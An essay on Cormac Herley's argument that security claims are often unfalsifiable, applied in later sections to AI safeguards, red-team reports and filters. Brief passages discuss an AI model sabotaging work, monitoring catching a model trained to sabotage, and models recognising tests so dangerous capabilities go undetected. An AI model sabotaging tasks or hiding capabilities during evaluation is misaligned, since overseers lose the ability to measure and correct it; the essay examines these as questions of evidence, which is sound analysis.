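A security measure that works may still show no benefit because it is a backup. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them until one of the ships sinks. Attackers may also have ignored the hole the measure closes because they had an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare to show up in the data. Suppose it hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would have to follow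 nearly 50 million people with the measure, and as many without it, for a year.

Any of these explanations may be correct, so a null result is inconclusive. Redefining security doesn't help either. Herley and van Oorschot consider the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit one. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition, but it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key.

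Herley proposes making such claims refutable by stating when the measure should make a visible difference and what that difference should be. "Lifeboats improve safety" becomes "when a ship sinks, more of its passengers survive if it has lifeboats", which records of sinkings could refute. The rule about using different passwords could become "when thieves steal one site's passwords, people who used a different password elsewhere lose fewer of their other accounts over the next year".

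A claim of insecurity can be refuted only if its conditions are definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is not definite enough, because if no attack follows, one can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they are wrong. If they can't, he sees a real problem with the policy.

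### What attackers can do and what they will do

Claims of insecurity still can't be refuted if "insecure" instead means that someone can break the system, whether or not anyone will. Nobody can observe that a break-in is impossible. This definition also makes it hard to explain why most people ignore most security advice and rarely come to harm.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* explains this with the economics of crime. The internet had about two billion users when he wrote. Even if there were two million criminals, users would outnumber them 1,000 to 1, so most users can't have an attacker of their own who tries every method.

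A criminal who wants money also needs the average gain from an attack, counting failures, to exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he has to find a sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, despite decades of research.

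Breaking in may not pay much either. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to send the money on irreversibly, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million. Attackers also concentrate on a few flaws. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites research on a million internet users in which, for most types of software, the top 10 per cent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 per cent of attacks.

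These economics can change while the flaw stays the same. Herley classed guessing a password from the name of someone's dog as an attack that doesn't scale, because the attacker has to research each victim. If the research costs $1 per person and yields one bank account for every 5,000 people, each account costs the thief $5,000, more than many accounts hold. An AI agent that did the same research for one cent per person would cut that to $50. A claim that nobody will exploit a flaw therefore needs a date and an assumption about the attacker's costs.

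The argument also applies only to criminals who want money, not to spies or people seeking revenge. Herley concedes that a defender cannot neglect any defence if the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing.

### Replies to Herley

The most serious objection is that waiting for outcome data is a bad way to deal with rare catastrophes. Suppose that removing a safeguard creates a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. Ten years without the safeguard would still pass without a disaster 99 per cent of the time. Herley's repair works for lifeboats because ships have sunk before, but it helps little with a disaster that has never happened and that nobody can safely stage.

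Herley accepts that some properties are important enough to justify a formal guarantee, and that owners of very valuable targets may need every defence. But no budget covers everything that somebody considers indispensable, and he asks how anyone should choose among claims that no evidence can refute. People have used such claims to justify mass surveillance and backdoors in encryption as well as password rules.

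Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's argument "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand another airport check than to argue for dropping one, but said people can still estimate the benefits and drawbacks of different measures and choose between them, though this often relies more on judgment than science. One of his readers gave an example of a measure that had been relaxed. Companies used to rush out patches for flaws that let malicious programs spread by themselves. Such programs became rarer once criminals turned to making money, and companies moved these patches to their regular schedule because they decided that rushing was no longer worth it, even though nobody had proved it unnecessary.

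Marcel Böhme wants engineers to treat successful attacks as counterexamples to their proofs, and he extends the idea to all defences. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme (2025) treats security as a matter of degree and asks engineers to strengthen each defence against the most general version of any attack it missed. Böhme (2024) gives the iPhone as an example in *Guarantees in Security*. The ability to read and write kernel memory was once enough to remove Apple's restrictions, but two researchers who spoke in 2022 still had eight months of work to do once they had it.

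Böhme's method is a good way to improve claims that a defence is sufficient, but it doesn't solve Herley's problem. A successful attack shows that the defences were too weak. It never shows that one of them was unnecessary, so the method gives engineers no reason to remove any.

Others object that security is too unusual to be held to scientific standards, because attackers adapt, technology keeps changing and there are no permanent laws to discover. Herley and van Oorschot reply that biologists also study evolving adversaries and have few laws. They admit that falsifiability isn't a perfectly clear test. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made it famous, once said that Darwinism was untestable and later took it back.

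They also want researchers who publish an attack to say which belief it tests. Researchers learn little from breaking a system that everyone already considered insecure, and publishing the attack may lead readers to think they all need a new defence. Red-team reports on AI models would also be better if their writers stated which safety claim each successful attack refutes.

### Claims about AI in both directions

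One disaster would refute the claim that a model is safe, but no amount of time without a disaster can confirm it, and the same is true of the claim that a defence is sufficient. If someone says a model is dangerous without giving a date or conditions, a disaster would confirm the claim, but nothing can refute it just by failing to happen. Refuting the claim that a safeguard is indispensable would require showing that a model without it will never cause harm.

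Some sceptics reject warnings about AI because such warnings cannot be refuted. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who concludes that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation because they are unfalsifiable and because extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Such arguments appear mostly in the popular media, and according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptics' position rigorously.

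Herley's analysis supports Andreessen's complaint about warnings that give no date or conditions, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. "Somebody will guess this password" is equally hard to refute and is often true. Nobody can confirm the opposite claim, that AI will never cause a catastrophe, by observation.

AI safeguards can also accumulate as password rules did. Suppose a developer adds a filter after each incident until there are 20, and each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, together they block 18 per cent of harmless requests. A month without incidents would not show that any one of the filters is unnecessary.

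Developers have an advantage over people who give password advice because they can run copies of a model with and without a filter and send both the same attacks. Yang's finding that extra cloud rules added nothing to three AI judges is evidence of this kind. It is a reason to drop the rules in that setting, though attackers might change their methods if they learned the rules were gone.

### Rewriting real claims

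Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report called the risk of a catastrophe very low but not negligible. Even a real act of sabotage wouldn't strictly contradict this, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A version that evidence could refute would be:

*Given 3,000 realistic chances to sabotage work, which it can't tell apart from ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4 will take fewer than one in 1,000. If engineers train a copy of the model to commit sabotage, the company's monitoring will catch at least 90 per cent of its attempts.*

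Ten acts of sabotage in the 3,000 trials would be strong evidence against the first sentence, because a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would commit at least that many in only about one such test in 900. The new version covers less than the original because it doesn't mention catastrophe. The condition about ordinary tasks would also be hard to meet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected if models recognise tests. One undetected capability would confirm that this can happen, but any number of models without one would leave the warning standing. A version that could fail would be:

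*Of the next 20 leading models whose developers report that a listed dangerous capability is absent, outside teams with full access and six months to search will find it in at least three. Most of these will be among the ten models that are best at recognising tests.*

If the teams found it in two models or fewer, the claim would be wrong. The experts could fairly object that they had warned only of a possibility, and that even a small possibility may justify precautions. They could choose a smaller number, but if they give no number, no finding can count against their warning.

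Recommendations can avoid this kind of test. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of AI audit as a minimum, and Herley would say that a recommendation by itself is not a claim. Brundage and colleagues could add a prediction, for example that at least five of the first 20 audits will find an important error in a company's safety claims that its own staff had missed.

### Who has to prove what

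People who disagree about a safeguard often disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. The table applies the main views to AI.

| View | Who has to produce evidence | What would be enough | Main risk of the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional threat model | Whoever wants to release a model or drop a safeguard | An argument that covers every attack in the threat model | Useful models stay unreleased and needless safeguards accumulate |
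| Herley | Whoever says that a safeguard is needed | Better outcomes under conditions stated in advance | The safeguard is missing the first time it matters |
| Andreessen | Whoever warns of a catastrophe | Extraordinary proof | The proof comes too late to act on |
| Schneier | Both sides | Estimates of costs and benefits that can be compared | The estimates are badly wrong about rare events |
| Böhme | Critics, whom the developer encourages or pays to look | A successful attack | The first successful attack does irreversible harm |

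A safety case follows the first view, since the developer has to make the argument before using the system.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when neither side can produce the evidence. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The filter is worth its price if it lowers the annual chance of disaster by more than one in 5,000. Nobody could observe enough companies for enough years to detect an effect that small. A company will therefore remove the filter if it demands outcome data from supporters, and keep it if it demands proof from critics that removal is safe.
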